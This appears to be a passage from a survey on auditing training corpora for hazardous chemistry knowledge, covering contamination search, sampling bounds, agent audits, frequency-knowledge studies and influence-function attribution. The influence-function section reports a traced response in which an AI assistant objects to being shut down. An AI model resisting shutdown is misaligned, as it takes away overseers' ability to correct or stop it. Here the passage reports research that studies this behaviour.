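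Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed that rephrased text can easily escape rules based on shared sequences of words. They had a language model paraphrase questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, or translate them into Chinese. They then tried to detect the new versions by looking for shared sequences of ten words. This method scored zero on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The score is partly a result of their rephrasing procedure, which rejected versions that the detector still caught, but versions that it missed were not hard to produce.

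Models also learned from the text that the search could not find. Training on the rephrased questions raised the score of Meta's Llama 2 13B from 54.8 to 85.9 percent on MMLU, and from 28.7 to 95.3 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are extreme cases, because the MMLU models went through the rephrased test 16 times, whereas a real corpus might contain a paraphrase once. But they show that a search can return nothing even when the corpus contains relevant text that has a large effect on the model.

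Rephrased questions also occur in real training data. Yang and colleagues built a better detector, which first finds passages with similar meanings and then asks GPT-4 whether they are the same question. It scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on the rephrased MMLU questions. It also found versions of 8.5 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, in a sample of RedPajama and 18.9 percent in a sample of The Stack, both open corpora. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that the data for OLMo 3 also contained many questions with the same meaning as benchmark items, even though the developers had tried hard to filter out duplicates.

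Translated text needs particular care because some tools for finding similar meanings work in only one language. One tool that Yang and colleagues tested scored 0.985 on paraphrased sociology questions in English and 0.020 on the Chinese versions. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) avoided this problem in its dataset by searching the English originals before machine-translating them into 36 languages. This approach is sensible for any synthetic data whose sources are still available.

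Exact searches can still show that text is present. Xu and colleagues used infini-gram mini to check 24 benchmarks. They divided each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and called it "dirty" if at least 80 percent of the strings occurred in a corpus. In DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte web corpus, 27.7 percent of the MMLU questions they checked were dirty, as were 40.1 percent of the passages from SQuAD, a reading test, but none of the HumanEval problems were. Yang and colleagues searched different corpora, so the two HumanEval results are not directly comparable, but an exact search would probably have missed many of the versions they found.

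Xu and colleagues also looked at what the matching documents contained. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6 percent of the dirty items appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, but 10.9 percent appeared without any answer. In a Common Crawl release from early 2025, 30.2 percent appeared without any answer. A search for chemical names is even less reliable for finding useful information, because a page can name a substance many times without explaining anything about it.

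An auditor could adapt the method of Yang and colleagues by searching the corpus with each of the 408 chemistry questions in WMDP and asking a model whether any of the closest passages contain the answer. This would be a better test than counting names, but it would cover only the facts those questions ask about, whereas contamination researchers have a complete list of what they need to find.

### What zero hits and 1,000 hits imply

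Suppose an auditor draws one million documents at random from a corpus of ten billion, reads all of them and finds no hazardous chemistry. If a share *p* of the corpus is hazardous, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* documents is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. To get a 95 percent upper confidence limit, the auditor sets this chance to 5 percent, which gives *np* ≈ 3, or *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

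If an auditor samples a million documents and finds none that are hazardous, the hazardous share of the corpus could still be as high as three in a million. In a corpus of ten billion documents, that is about 30,000 hazardous documents. If the auditor also overlooks one hazardous document in five, the limit rises to 37,500. Sampling is therefore a poor way to show that rare text is absent, though it works well for measuring something that makes up 2 percent of a corpus.

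The rule also assumes that the auditor picks documents independently. In their report on FineWeb-2, Altemir Marinas and colleagues note that an earlier study examined about 1 percent of the files in Common Crawl, and that partial samples may miss rare clusters of harmful text. If one website's pages are all in a few files, a sample of whole files could easily miss them all. Counting each page as a separate draw would make the limit look much tighter than it is.

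Searching the whole corpus avoids sampling error, but the search can still miss relevant documents. If a search with 80 percent recall returns 1,000 documents and all of them are relevant, the corpus contains about 1,000 / 0.8 = 1,250 relevant documents, so the search missed about 250. If only 900 of the 1,000 are relevant, the estimate falls to 1,125, of which the search missed about 225.

Zero hits are harder to interpret because misses are rarely independent. If they were, a search with an 80 percent chance of finding each relevant document would miss both of two relevant documents only 4 percent of the time, and all of ten almost never, so an empty result would be strong evidence that there was little or nothing to find. But if the search terms are all in English, the search may miss every relevant page in Serbian, however many there are. An average recall of 80 percent, measured mostly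 on English pages, would not reveal this.

Both calculations require an estimate of recall. The auditor can get one by collecting relevant documents another way, such as asking specialists, and checking how many of those documents the search finds. The collection should include different languages, names and kinds of document, because a search is likely to fail on these variations.

### Audits run by AI agents

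All of these methods require someone to decide in advance what to look for. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) left that decision to an AI agent. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 access to the 26.5 million documents in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual web corpus, and asked it to find systematic defects without telling it which defects to expect. The agent could compute statistics on the whole corpus, search it and read up to 300 documents. It had to turn each finding into a rule that a computer could apply to every document.

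Three runs, costing $2.21 to $2.84 each, produced seven distinct findings. The largest was a machine-generated content farm that had passed the developers' filters. Its 1.4 million documents made up 5.3 percent of the corpus. A native speaker then labelled samples without knowing where they came from, and the labels supported six of the seven findings. In those six, 53 to 100 percent of the labelled documents were defective, compared with 8 percent in a random sample.

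The agent was not clearly better than a simpler method. Šuppa and colleagues also had the same model read 300 documents that the language-detection software had been unsure about. That cost $1.03 and led to four confirmed rules, whereas each agent run led to two or three. But the agent also measured how common each defect was across the whole corpus.

For hazardous chemistry, the main limitation is that the agent looked for common problems. Its smallest confirmed finding covered about 32,000 documents, or 0.12 percent of the corpus, roughly twice the share of English documents with a hit in the Apertus search. Šuppa and colleagues also did not measure recall, so the number of defective documents the rules missed is unknown.

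A model may be more immediately useful for reading the hits from an ordinary search. Šuppa and colleagues estimate that classifying short extracts with Claude Sonnet 5 costs $3.42 per thousand documents. At that price, sorting the 2.96 million English hits in Apertus into instructions and ordinary mentions would cost about $10,000. Sorting them would make the count far more informative, but it wouldn't find the documents that the 17 terms missed.

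## How well counts predict what a model knows

A search gives an auditor a count, such as 1,000 documents that mention both a substance and its melting point. The presence argument also assumes that the model learned what those documents state, and *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that models often haven't. The experiment tested nanochat, a family of small open models, on questions whose answers appear in the models' pretraining data. The models answered first from memory and then with a passage from that data that contained the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the passage multiplied accuracy by 2.4 for the smallest of three models and by 1.9 for the largest, so even the largest answered only about half as many questions correctly from memory as it did with the passage.

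The obvious clue to which half a model will recall is how often the corpus states each fact.

### Early findings on frequency

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested whether models do arithmetic equally well with all numbers. They used three models trained on the Pile, an open English corpus of about 800 gigabytes. They counted how often each number below 100 appears in the Pile, then measured how accurately the models multiplied it by every number from 1 to 50. Their main measure, the performance gap, is the average accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers minus the average on the least frequent tenth.

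With two worked examples in the prompt, the largest model, GPT-J-6B, got 35.9 percent of the multiplications right, and the gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers was 77.6 points. For addition, it got 88.2 percent right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the rare numbers appear in the Pile millions of times, so the model was trained on all of them. But the gap was very small when the model converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, with eight examples in the prompt. Frequency seems to matter much less when a model has learned a simple rule. Part of the multiplication gap may have little to do with frequency, because common numbers are often round ones, such as 10 and 20, which are easier to multiply.

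Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, did the same kind of study for facts. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they treated every document that mentions both Dante and Florence as relevant. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM rose from 25 percent at about 10 relevant documents to more than 55 percent at about 10,000, or roughly ten points for every tenfold increase. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, this model was over four times as accurate as a BLOOM model with 560 million parameters.

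The counts were rough. When the researchers read one "relevant" document for each of 300 questions, 33 percent contained the answer and another 27 percent had related information. A count of 1,000 therefore means about 330 documents that state the fact. The researchers also discarded questions with no relevant documents, because a zero probably meant that the software had failed to recognise a name. Their curve starts at one document, so it does not show how accurate a model is on facts missing from its corpus, which the absence argument would need.

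In the same study, rankings of the TriviaQA questions by document count were very similar across five corpora, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. For general knowledge, an auditor without access to a model's training corpus could therefore use counts from an open corpus instead. This would fail for a subject that the developer had deliberately filtered out.

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That estimate is of limited use now because it extrapolates from one family of models, from a time when the largest models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion, so a fact that appeared in ten documents then might appear in several hundred now.

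How well counts predict accuracy also depends on the model's size and how long it has trained. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, repeated the arithmetic and trivia tests on models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They tested copies of each model saved during training. A correlation between counts and accuracy appeared only after 65,000 steps, 45 percent of the way through, and mainly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. Smaller models rarely answered correctly, however common the terms were.

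A possible explanation comes from a 2026 paper by Jing Huang and colleagues, which the blog post *bigger models remember the rare stuff long enough to learn it* summarises. A larger network can better preserve the weak signal from rare material until the next example appears, even as common material keeps changing the network's weights. A count that was too low for one model may therefore be high enough for a larger one.

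### Size-dependent Mutual Information

Ideally, a developer would predict what a model will know before paying to train it. *Beyond Scaling* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure for this, Size-dependent Mutual Information (SMI), which uses only word counts and the model's size.

They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Apple, headquarters and Cupertino. *P(s)* is the share of paragraphs in the corpus that mention the subject, *P(o)* is the share that mention the object, and *P(s,o)* is the share that mention both. The calculation has three steps:

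1. *I* = *P(s,o)* × log₂[*P(s,o)* / (*P(s)* × *P(o)*)]
2. *M* = (log₂ *I* + 30) / 30
3. SMI = *M* raised to the power 1 + 1/log₂ *N*, where *N* is the number of parameters

The fraction in the first step compares how often the subject and object appear together with how often they would by chance. Jiang and colleagues include it because they expect specific names to be easier to learn about. "Apple" occurs in so many contexts that a model may have trouble linking it to Cupertino, whereas "NVIDIA" mostly appears in text about the company. The second step puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. The third lowers the score slightly more for smaller models, since the exponent is 1.033 for a billion parameters and 1.027 for 176 billion. In an earlier version of the paper, the exponent was 1 + 1/Φ, where Φ is the number of parameters in billions, which lowered small models' scores far more.

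The researchers give counts for some facts on which the model's accuracy is surprising given how often they occur. The calculation below uses two of these facts and assumes a corpus of one billion paragraphs and a model with 13 billion parameters.

| | Csepel SC has its headquarters in Budapest | Paris is located in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs with the subject | 398 | 20,902,571 |
| Paragraphs with the object | 748,860 | 59,408,155 |
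| Paragraphs with both | 172 | 3,761,610 |
| *I* | 0.0000016 | 0.0060 |
| *M* | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| SMI | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Measured accuracy | 65.5% | 4.3% |

SMI ranks these two facts in the wrong order, as a simple count does. Its correction for specificity reduces the Paris fact's lead from a factor of 2^14.4 by simple count to 2^11.9 by *I*, which is not nearly enough to reverse the order. The low score for Paris is also partly an artefact of the test, because a model that completes "Paris is located in" with "France" may still know that Paris is in Europe.

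The formula has no term for the relation, either. If a person was born and died in the same city, it gives both facts the same score, even if the corpus mentions the birth a thousand times and the death once. It also could not distinguish a chemical's melting point from any other number in the same paragraphs.

SMI does much better on averages. Jiang and colleagues tested 24 models on 12,671 facts, asking about each fact 20 times in each of 20 wordings. One model's accuracy on birthplaces ranged from 18.6 to 28.2 percent depending on the wording. For each model, they then fitted a straight line between SMI and accuracy and calculated R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the line explains.

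| | Logarithm of the simple count | SMI |
|---|---|---|
| R², models above 1 billion parameters | 0.57 to 0.78 | 0.72 to 0.87 |
| R², smallest model (14 million parameters) | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Typical error on a single fact, models above 1 billion parameters | 27 to 32 points | 25 to 29 points |

The last row gives the square roots of the paper's mean squared errors. These errors are large, given that even the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM scored below 20 percent on the whole set of facts. R² looks much better because the researchers grouped facts with similar scores and averaged their accuracy before fitting the line, which removes most of the differences between individual facts. Almost all the improvement over simple counts came from correcting for specificity. Adjusting for model size never raised R² by more than about 0.005.

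These results are also not true forecasts, because the researchers fitted each line to a model they had already tested. To predict what a new model will know before training it, a developer would have to use the line from an older model and assume it still applied.

Jiang and colleagues argue that there is an upper bound on what a model can learn from pretraining, however good the data. The earlier version of their paper put the bound at 64 to 77 percent accuracy for four models, and the later version puts it at 53 to 63 percent for the same four. Both ranges assume an SMI of 1, which no fact can reach. Even if a subject and object always appeared together, *I* could be at most about 0.53, and only if the pair appeared in 37 percent of all paragraphs. The supposed bound is the value at the end of a fitted line, and accuracy on a single fact can be well above that line, as it is for Csepel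 SC.

### Whether frequency is the cause

Frequent facts differ from rare ones in other ways that could explain why models answer questions about them correctly. They tend to be linked to more facts, so a model that hasn't retained Dante's birthplace may still answer Florence because text about his exile or his poetry mentions the city. They may also be easier to guess, since a common answer such as London is a good guess for many questions about cities.

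Rare facts can be easy to guess too. Jiang and colleagues found that models identified Liis Lemsalu as a citizen of Estonia 57 percent of the time, although only 160 paragraphs mention both. They attribute this to specificity, since Estonia appears in about half of the 307 paragraphs that mention Lemsalu. But a model that had learned what Estonian names look like could have guessed the answer without those paragraphs. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from text that states it.

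Kandpal and colleagues checked whether the questions about rare facts in their trivia tests were simply harder. People who could see the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions are not harder to understand, but their answers could still be harder to guess. The researchers also counted documents that mention only the subject or only the answer. Neither count predicted model accuracy on questions where the two appear together in fewer than five documents, which suggests that appearing together matters more than how well known either one is.

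They then picked 100 questions from each frequency band and deleted every relevant document from C4, the filtered web crawl, which removed about 30 percent of the corpus. They trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on what was left and compared it with one trained on all of C4. Both models did badly on the rare facts, but the model trained without the documents did much worse than the other on the frequent ones.

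This is good evidence that the documents helped cause the correct answers, but it does not isolate the effect of repetition. Deleting every page that mentions both Dante and Florence also deletes much other information about them. The second model also trained for 30 percent fewer steps, and without a comparison set of questions whose documents were kept, it is hard to say how much of the drop came from the shorter training.

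### Facts inserted at controlled frequencies

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by inventing facts, since a model cannot have learned them anywhere else. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) did this as one of ten experiments they ran while training a single model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. Together, the experiments changed only 1.8 percent of the training data and hardly affected the model's general performance. It scored 55.15 percent on 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions, compared with 55.51 percent for the same model trained without the experiments.

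The experiment on knowledge used four short texts about fictional but realistic subjects, each paraphrased 10,000 times by another model. Every 1,000 steps, the training software measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answers to a set of questions. If this probability was more than 5 percent below a rising target, the software increased the number of paraphrases in the next batch of data, at first by doubling it. If it was more than 5 percent above the target, the software reduced the number.

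The software inserted 26 million tokens in total, or 0.012 percent of the training data, which is 6.5 million tokens for each text. The model answered 25 percent of the questions correctly. This modest score after so much repetition partly reflects the target, because the software inserted less text whenever the model was ahead of it. Bordt and Pawelczyk also warn that paraphrases by a small model may be less informative than natural text.

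BLOOM, by contrast, answered a quarter of the trivia questions that had only about ten relevant documents, but it was over 100 times larger, and some of its answers may have been good guesses. Real facts also fit in with other things a model has learned, whereas a fictional place has no history, neighbours or famous residents. Invented facts help isolate the effect of frequency, but experiments that use them probably overestimate how much repetition a real fact needs.

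How well a model learns a fact may depend on the fact's share of the corpus rather than its count. In insertion experiments that mixed synthetic biographies with web text, a model memorised almost none of the biographies when their share was below a critical level, even after long training, but memorised them quickly above that level. The critical share depended on the model's size. If real facts behave in the same way, 1,000 documents stating a fact could teach a model more in a corpus of a billion documents than in a corpus of ten billion, so an auditor should report the size of the corpus along with the count.

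Bordt and Pawelczyk tested repetition more directly by inserting the answers to benchmark questions into training data. Four repetitions raised accuracy on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19. Most of the effect of the smaller numbers of repetitions had disappeared by the end of training. In another of their experiments, the model reproduced 74.4 percent of a set of passages word for word, although none of them appeared in that exact form in its training data and an exact search would have returned a count of zero.

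Evidence is mixed on whether models remember data better when they see it later in training. Biderman and colleagues found that models were about as likely to memorise passages from early in training as from late in training, while Bordt and Pawelczyk found signs that later data had more influence. Post-training can also change what a model remembers. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon et al., 2026) reports that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, causes low to moderate forgetting overall but also moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic. Counts from the pretraining data would not reflect either change.

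### Limits on storage

A model with a fixed number of parameters can hold only a limited amount of information, which gives a different kind of upper bound. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimated this limit by training models on controlled sets of facts. They measured knowledge in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely answers. Their models could store about 2 bits per parameter, even with each parameter compressed to 8 bits. According to Jiang and colleagues, reaching this level took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, so a model that has seen most facts less often will probably store less.

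A model with 7 billion parameters, for example, could store 14 billion bits. Choosing one city from 1,000 equally likely ones takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97), so the model could store about 1.4 billion facts of that size. If its corpus contained 10 billion such facts, it would fail to store at least 86 percent of them.

This bound does not identify which facts the model is missing. Even if each answer to the 408 chemistry questions in WMDP took a generous 1,000 bits, all of them together would take 408,000 bits, or about 204,000 parameters, which is 0.003 percent of the model. The model could lack 86 percent of the facts in its corpus and still have stored all of these answers. An auditor might guess that the missing facts are the rare ones, but that would again be a prediction from frequency, not a consequence of the storage limit.

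The limit is more useful for very small models. A model with a million parameters could hold about 250 kilobytes, so it could not contain a large chemical database. But the limit is on stored facts, and a rule that takes very little space can give the answers to an unlimited number of questions. For example, a short program can multiply any two numbers.

### Averages, single facts and skills

Counts can be useful despite their large errors on single facts, mainly because averaging reduces the error. If a forecast is typically wrong by 28 points for each fact, and the errors are independent, the error for the average of 408 facts is about 1.4 points (28/√408). An auditor could then predict a model's overall score on a chemistry test quite accurately without knowing which questions it would get right.

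In practice the errors would not be independent. If a formula works less well for chemistry than for birthplaces, it will be wrong in the same direction on most of the chemistry questions, so averaging won't cancel the errors out. Jiang and colleagues tested 15 kinds of simple relation, such as a person's birthplace or the location of an organisation's headquarters. An auditor who wanted to predict chemistry scores would need to fit the line again using harmless chemistry questions, and still couldn't be sure the result applied to hazardous ones. Even a model with a low average may know the one fact an auditor cares about most, and with errors of 25 to 29 points, a count can't show whether it does.

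Counts predict skills less well, as another experiment by Bordt and Pawelczyk illustrates. They added 500,000 school mathematics problems, which made up 0.09 percent of the training data. None took more than ten steps to solve.

| Steps needed | Without the added problems | With the added problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 51.5% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 12 | 2.6% | 6.4% |

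The same half a million examples made the model nearly perfect at one-step problems but barely better at ten-step ones than random guessing, which scores 4.3 percent. The number of examples alone would therefore have predicted its performance poorly. The model improved slightly on twelve-step problems, although none of the added problems was that long. A smaller model, with 179 million parameters, did not develop the skill, even though it had trained on the same kind of problems and could answer some of the questions about the fictional texts.

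## Tracing an answer to the documents that caused it

Counts can suggest what a model knows, but they don't identify the documents it learned from. Training-data attribution tries to identify those documents by estimating how the model's output would change if the developer added, removed or reweighted particular training examples. For a chemistry answer, it would estimate how much less likely the answer would be if the developer had trained the model without a certain document. A word-for-word match, such as OLMoTrace finds, can't show how much a document affected the answer.

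The direct way to find out whether a document caused an answer is to retrain the model without it, but that takes a whole training run for each document. The result would also be noisy, since the starting weights and the order of the documents affect what a model learns. As Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC*, most attribution methods therefore predict how newly trained models would behave on average, rather than how one particular model would.

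### The influence function

Most methods start from the influence function, a formula from 1970s statistics that Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) adapted to large models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. Call the model's weights θ and its loss on a document *L*(*d*, θ). The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that the document actually contains. Suppose training finds the weights that minimise *J*(θ), the average loss over *N* documents. If one document *d* then gets a small extra weight ε, the best weights are those that minimise

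*J*(θ) + ε *L*(*d*, θ)

The gradient of a loss, written ∇, is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. At a minimum all the slopes are zero, so

∇*J*(θ) + ε ∇*L*(*d*, θ) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how the best weights move:

*H* (dθ/dε) + ∇*L*(*d*, θ) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*d*, θ)

Here *H* is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of *J*. By the chain rule, the effect on *Q*, the model's loss on the answer being studied, is

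d*Q*/dε = −∇*Q*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*d*, θ)

In words, the influence of a document is minus the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the document gradient. Each part has a fairly simple meaning:

- The document gradient shows which weights matter for predicting the document, and in which direction.
- The inverse Hessian adjusts for how strongly the rest of the corpus holds each weight in place. A weight moves little if moving it would greatly increase the loss on other documents.
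- The query gradient converts the movement of the weights into a change in the loss on the answer.
- The minus sign is there because extra weight on a document moves the model in the direction that lowers the document's loss.

A document in the corpus has a weight of 1/*N*, so removing it corresponds to ε = −1/*N*.

Suppose a model has two weights and 1,000 training documents. If the Hessian's off-diagonal entries are zero, multiplying a vector by its inverse divides each component by the corresponding weight's curvature.

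| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Document gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Curvature | 4 | 1 |
| Document gradient divided by curvature | 0.5 | 1 |
| Query gradient | 1 | 3 |
| Product of the last two rows | 0.5 | 3 |

The products add up to 3.5, so the influence is −3.5. Removing the document would raise the query loss by about 3.5/1,000 = 0.0035. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, a probability of 50 percent would fall to about 49.8 percent. Without the curvature correction, the first weight would account for 40 percent of the total instead of 14 percent.

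This calculation is impossible for a large model because the Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. For 7 billion weights, that is 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would take about 100 million terabytes to store at two bytes each.

The derivation also assumes that training reaches a single best set of weights. In practice, developers stop before the loss reaches a minimum, and a large network may have many equally good sets of weights. Grosse and colleagues therefore instead estimate how the model would change if it fitted the document better while its weights and outputs stayed close to their current values. They expect this estimate to miss larger changes, such as the model reorganising how it represents a subject.

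### Approximations for large models

One family of methods approximates the curvature. Grosse and colleagues used a technique called EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the software inverts two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 instead of a single table of a million by a million. This let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters, up from the previous record of 300 million for influence functions.

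Researchers found that the links between a response and the training passages that influenced it became more abstract as models grew. In one response they traced, an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the response but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential passages included a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

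A second family compresses the gradients. A document's gradient is as long as the model's list of weights, so storing one for every document is out of the question. TRAK, a method from 2023, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, refined this into TrackStar, which has four steps:

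1. Compute the gradient for a passage and divide each entry by the typical size of that weight's gradients.
2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers with a random matrix.
3. Apply an approximate curvature correction, which also plays down whatever all the queries have in common, such as the wording of the question.
4. Scale the list to a length of 1, so that passages with unusually large gradients don't come top for every query.

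The influence score is the dot product of the passage's list and the query's list. The software computes each passage's list only once, so new queries take little compute, but the lists take up a lot of space. The lists for the 365 million passages in the English part of C4 took up 87 terabytes, roughly 80 times what an infini-gram index of the same text would need.

Methods in a third family follow the training run itself. MAGIC treats the trained model's output as a function of the weight given to each training example, and calculates the slope of that function exactly. It works backward through the run, reloading the model's state at each step, calculating how the examples in that batch affected the final output, and adding up these contributions. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so their method can predict how one specific model would have differed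 if those examples had been weighted differently. Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

Model size is becoming a smaller obstacle for the methods that need less computation. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several of them on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four graphics processors. But each run in their benchmark scored only 512 training sequences, whereas a large corpus contains billions.

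### Testing the estimates against retraining

Researchers usually test an attribution method with the linear datamodeling score. They retrain a model many times, leaving out a different random part of the data each time, and record each retrained model's loss on a query. They then check whether the method's predictions rank the retrained models in the same order as the recorded losses. A score of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 is what chance would give.

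MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier when the researchers removed 1 percent of the data, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. It scored 0.97 on a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, where the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's scores fell as the researchers removed more data, up to 20 percent. None of these tests covered language model pretraining.

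A high score also doesn't mean that a method predicts the size of an effect. TRAK and EK-FAC gave predictions of the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions to plot them on the same graph as the real results.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic: in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, they found that influence functions did poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attribute this partly to approximation errors and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. Their most basic objection is that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. If so, better approximations alone would not make influence functions reliable.

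Pretraining a large model dozens of times to check an attribution method is too expensive. Chang and colleagues used a cheaper test, the tail-patch score. They trained the finished model for one more step on a passage the method had picked, then measured how much the probability of the answer rose. The score measures how much the finished model would gain from seeing the passage again, which may differ from what it gained the first time.

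### Documents that state a fact and documents that influence the answer

Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and asked it about 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. For each fact, they retrieved ten passages with TrackStar and ten with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query.

| | BM25 | TrackStar |
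|---|---|---|
| Facts for which at least one of the ten passages stated the fact | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average rise in the answer's probability after one more training step | 0.83 points | 2.11 points |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had over twice the effect on the answer. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability of the answer by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's choices, so the gap was not due to BM25 picking bad passages.

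Many of the influential passages made the right answer easier to guess. The model correctly answered that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have associated the name with Ethiopia and guessed the capital. For a question about a man's native language, one influential passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible guess. Other results were noise, such as a podcast about games that ranked first for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

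The passages about names and birthplaces support the earlier suspicion that a model could guess Liis Lemsalu's citizenship from the name alone. This weakens the absence argument's premise that the model could not derive the answer from other information.

These results are compatible with the deletion experiment by Kandpal and colleagues, which removed all the documents about a fact. The tail-patch score measures the effect of training once more on a single passage. If the model can already state that Munich is in Germany, another page about Munich adds little, however important such pages were earlier in training. A low influence score on a finished model is therefore weak evidence that a document never mattered.

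The gap between the documents that state a fact and those that influence the answer narrowed as models became larger and were trained for longer, though it remained substantial even for the largest of the three models. This suggests that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact.

### Documents that show a procedure

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether models solve problems by recalling similar answers or by applying a method. They used EK-FAC on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they scored 5 million pretraining documents against 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical questions about simple arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations.

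They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question.

| | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps in the sample, but in documents ranked outside the top 500.

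The influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included documents that gave the method as a formula or code. Documents that influenced answers to one slope question also tended to influence answers to others with different numbers. This pattern was absent for most factual questions and for most control questions, which looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning.

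If chemistry works the same way, a search for the result of a particular calculation would miss the documents that matter most. A model could learn the method from pages about harmless substances and apply it to a hazardous one.

The study's 5 million documents contain 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the pretraining data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the influential documents they found were so relevant, and because it would be odd for a model to look up something as simple as subtracting small numbers. The study also left out the fine-tuning data, and its mathematical questions were much easier than those current models can solve.

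*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tested the importance of procedures by training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary language, code or mathematics, and found that this improved the later training. Changing the training data in this way gives stronger evidence of cause than an influence score does, but the artificial sequences are quite different from the web pages and code that Ruis and colleagues found.

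### How faithful the estimates are

Two papers from 2026 examine attribution methods that follow the training run, a type that had seemed the most accurate. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a large source of error was the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Existing formulas assumed stochastic gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its current gradient, but developers mostly use AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each weight's step separately.

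Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and tested both versions by leaving one example out of one training step and rerunning the rest. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and actual effects.

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Highest tested | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | Lowest tested | 0.480 | 0.842 |
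| Llama 3.2-1B | Highest tested | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Lowest tested | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The right formula reduced the error in every case, but the remaining error was larger at high learning rates, when each step changes the weights more. It also grew with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. Estimates for documents from early in a long pretraining run are therefore likely to be among the least accurate.

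*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on models trained from scratch on half web data and half synthetic arithmetic. The models had to add and then multiply, but in all the training problems with two operations, multiplication came first. On a full run of 30,518 steps with an 86-million-parameter model, the numbers grew so large that 44.7 percent of the scores overflowed. Capping the numbers fixed the overflow, but accuracy measured against retraining was still only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, which is close to chance.

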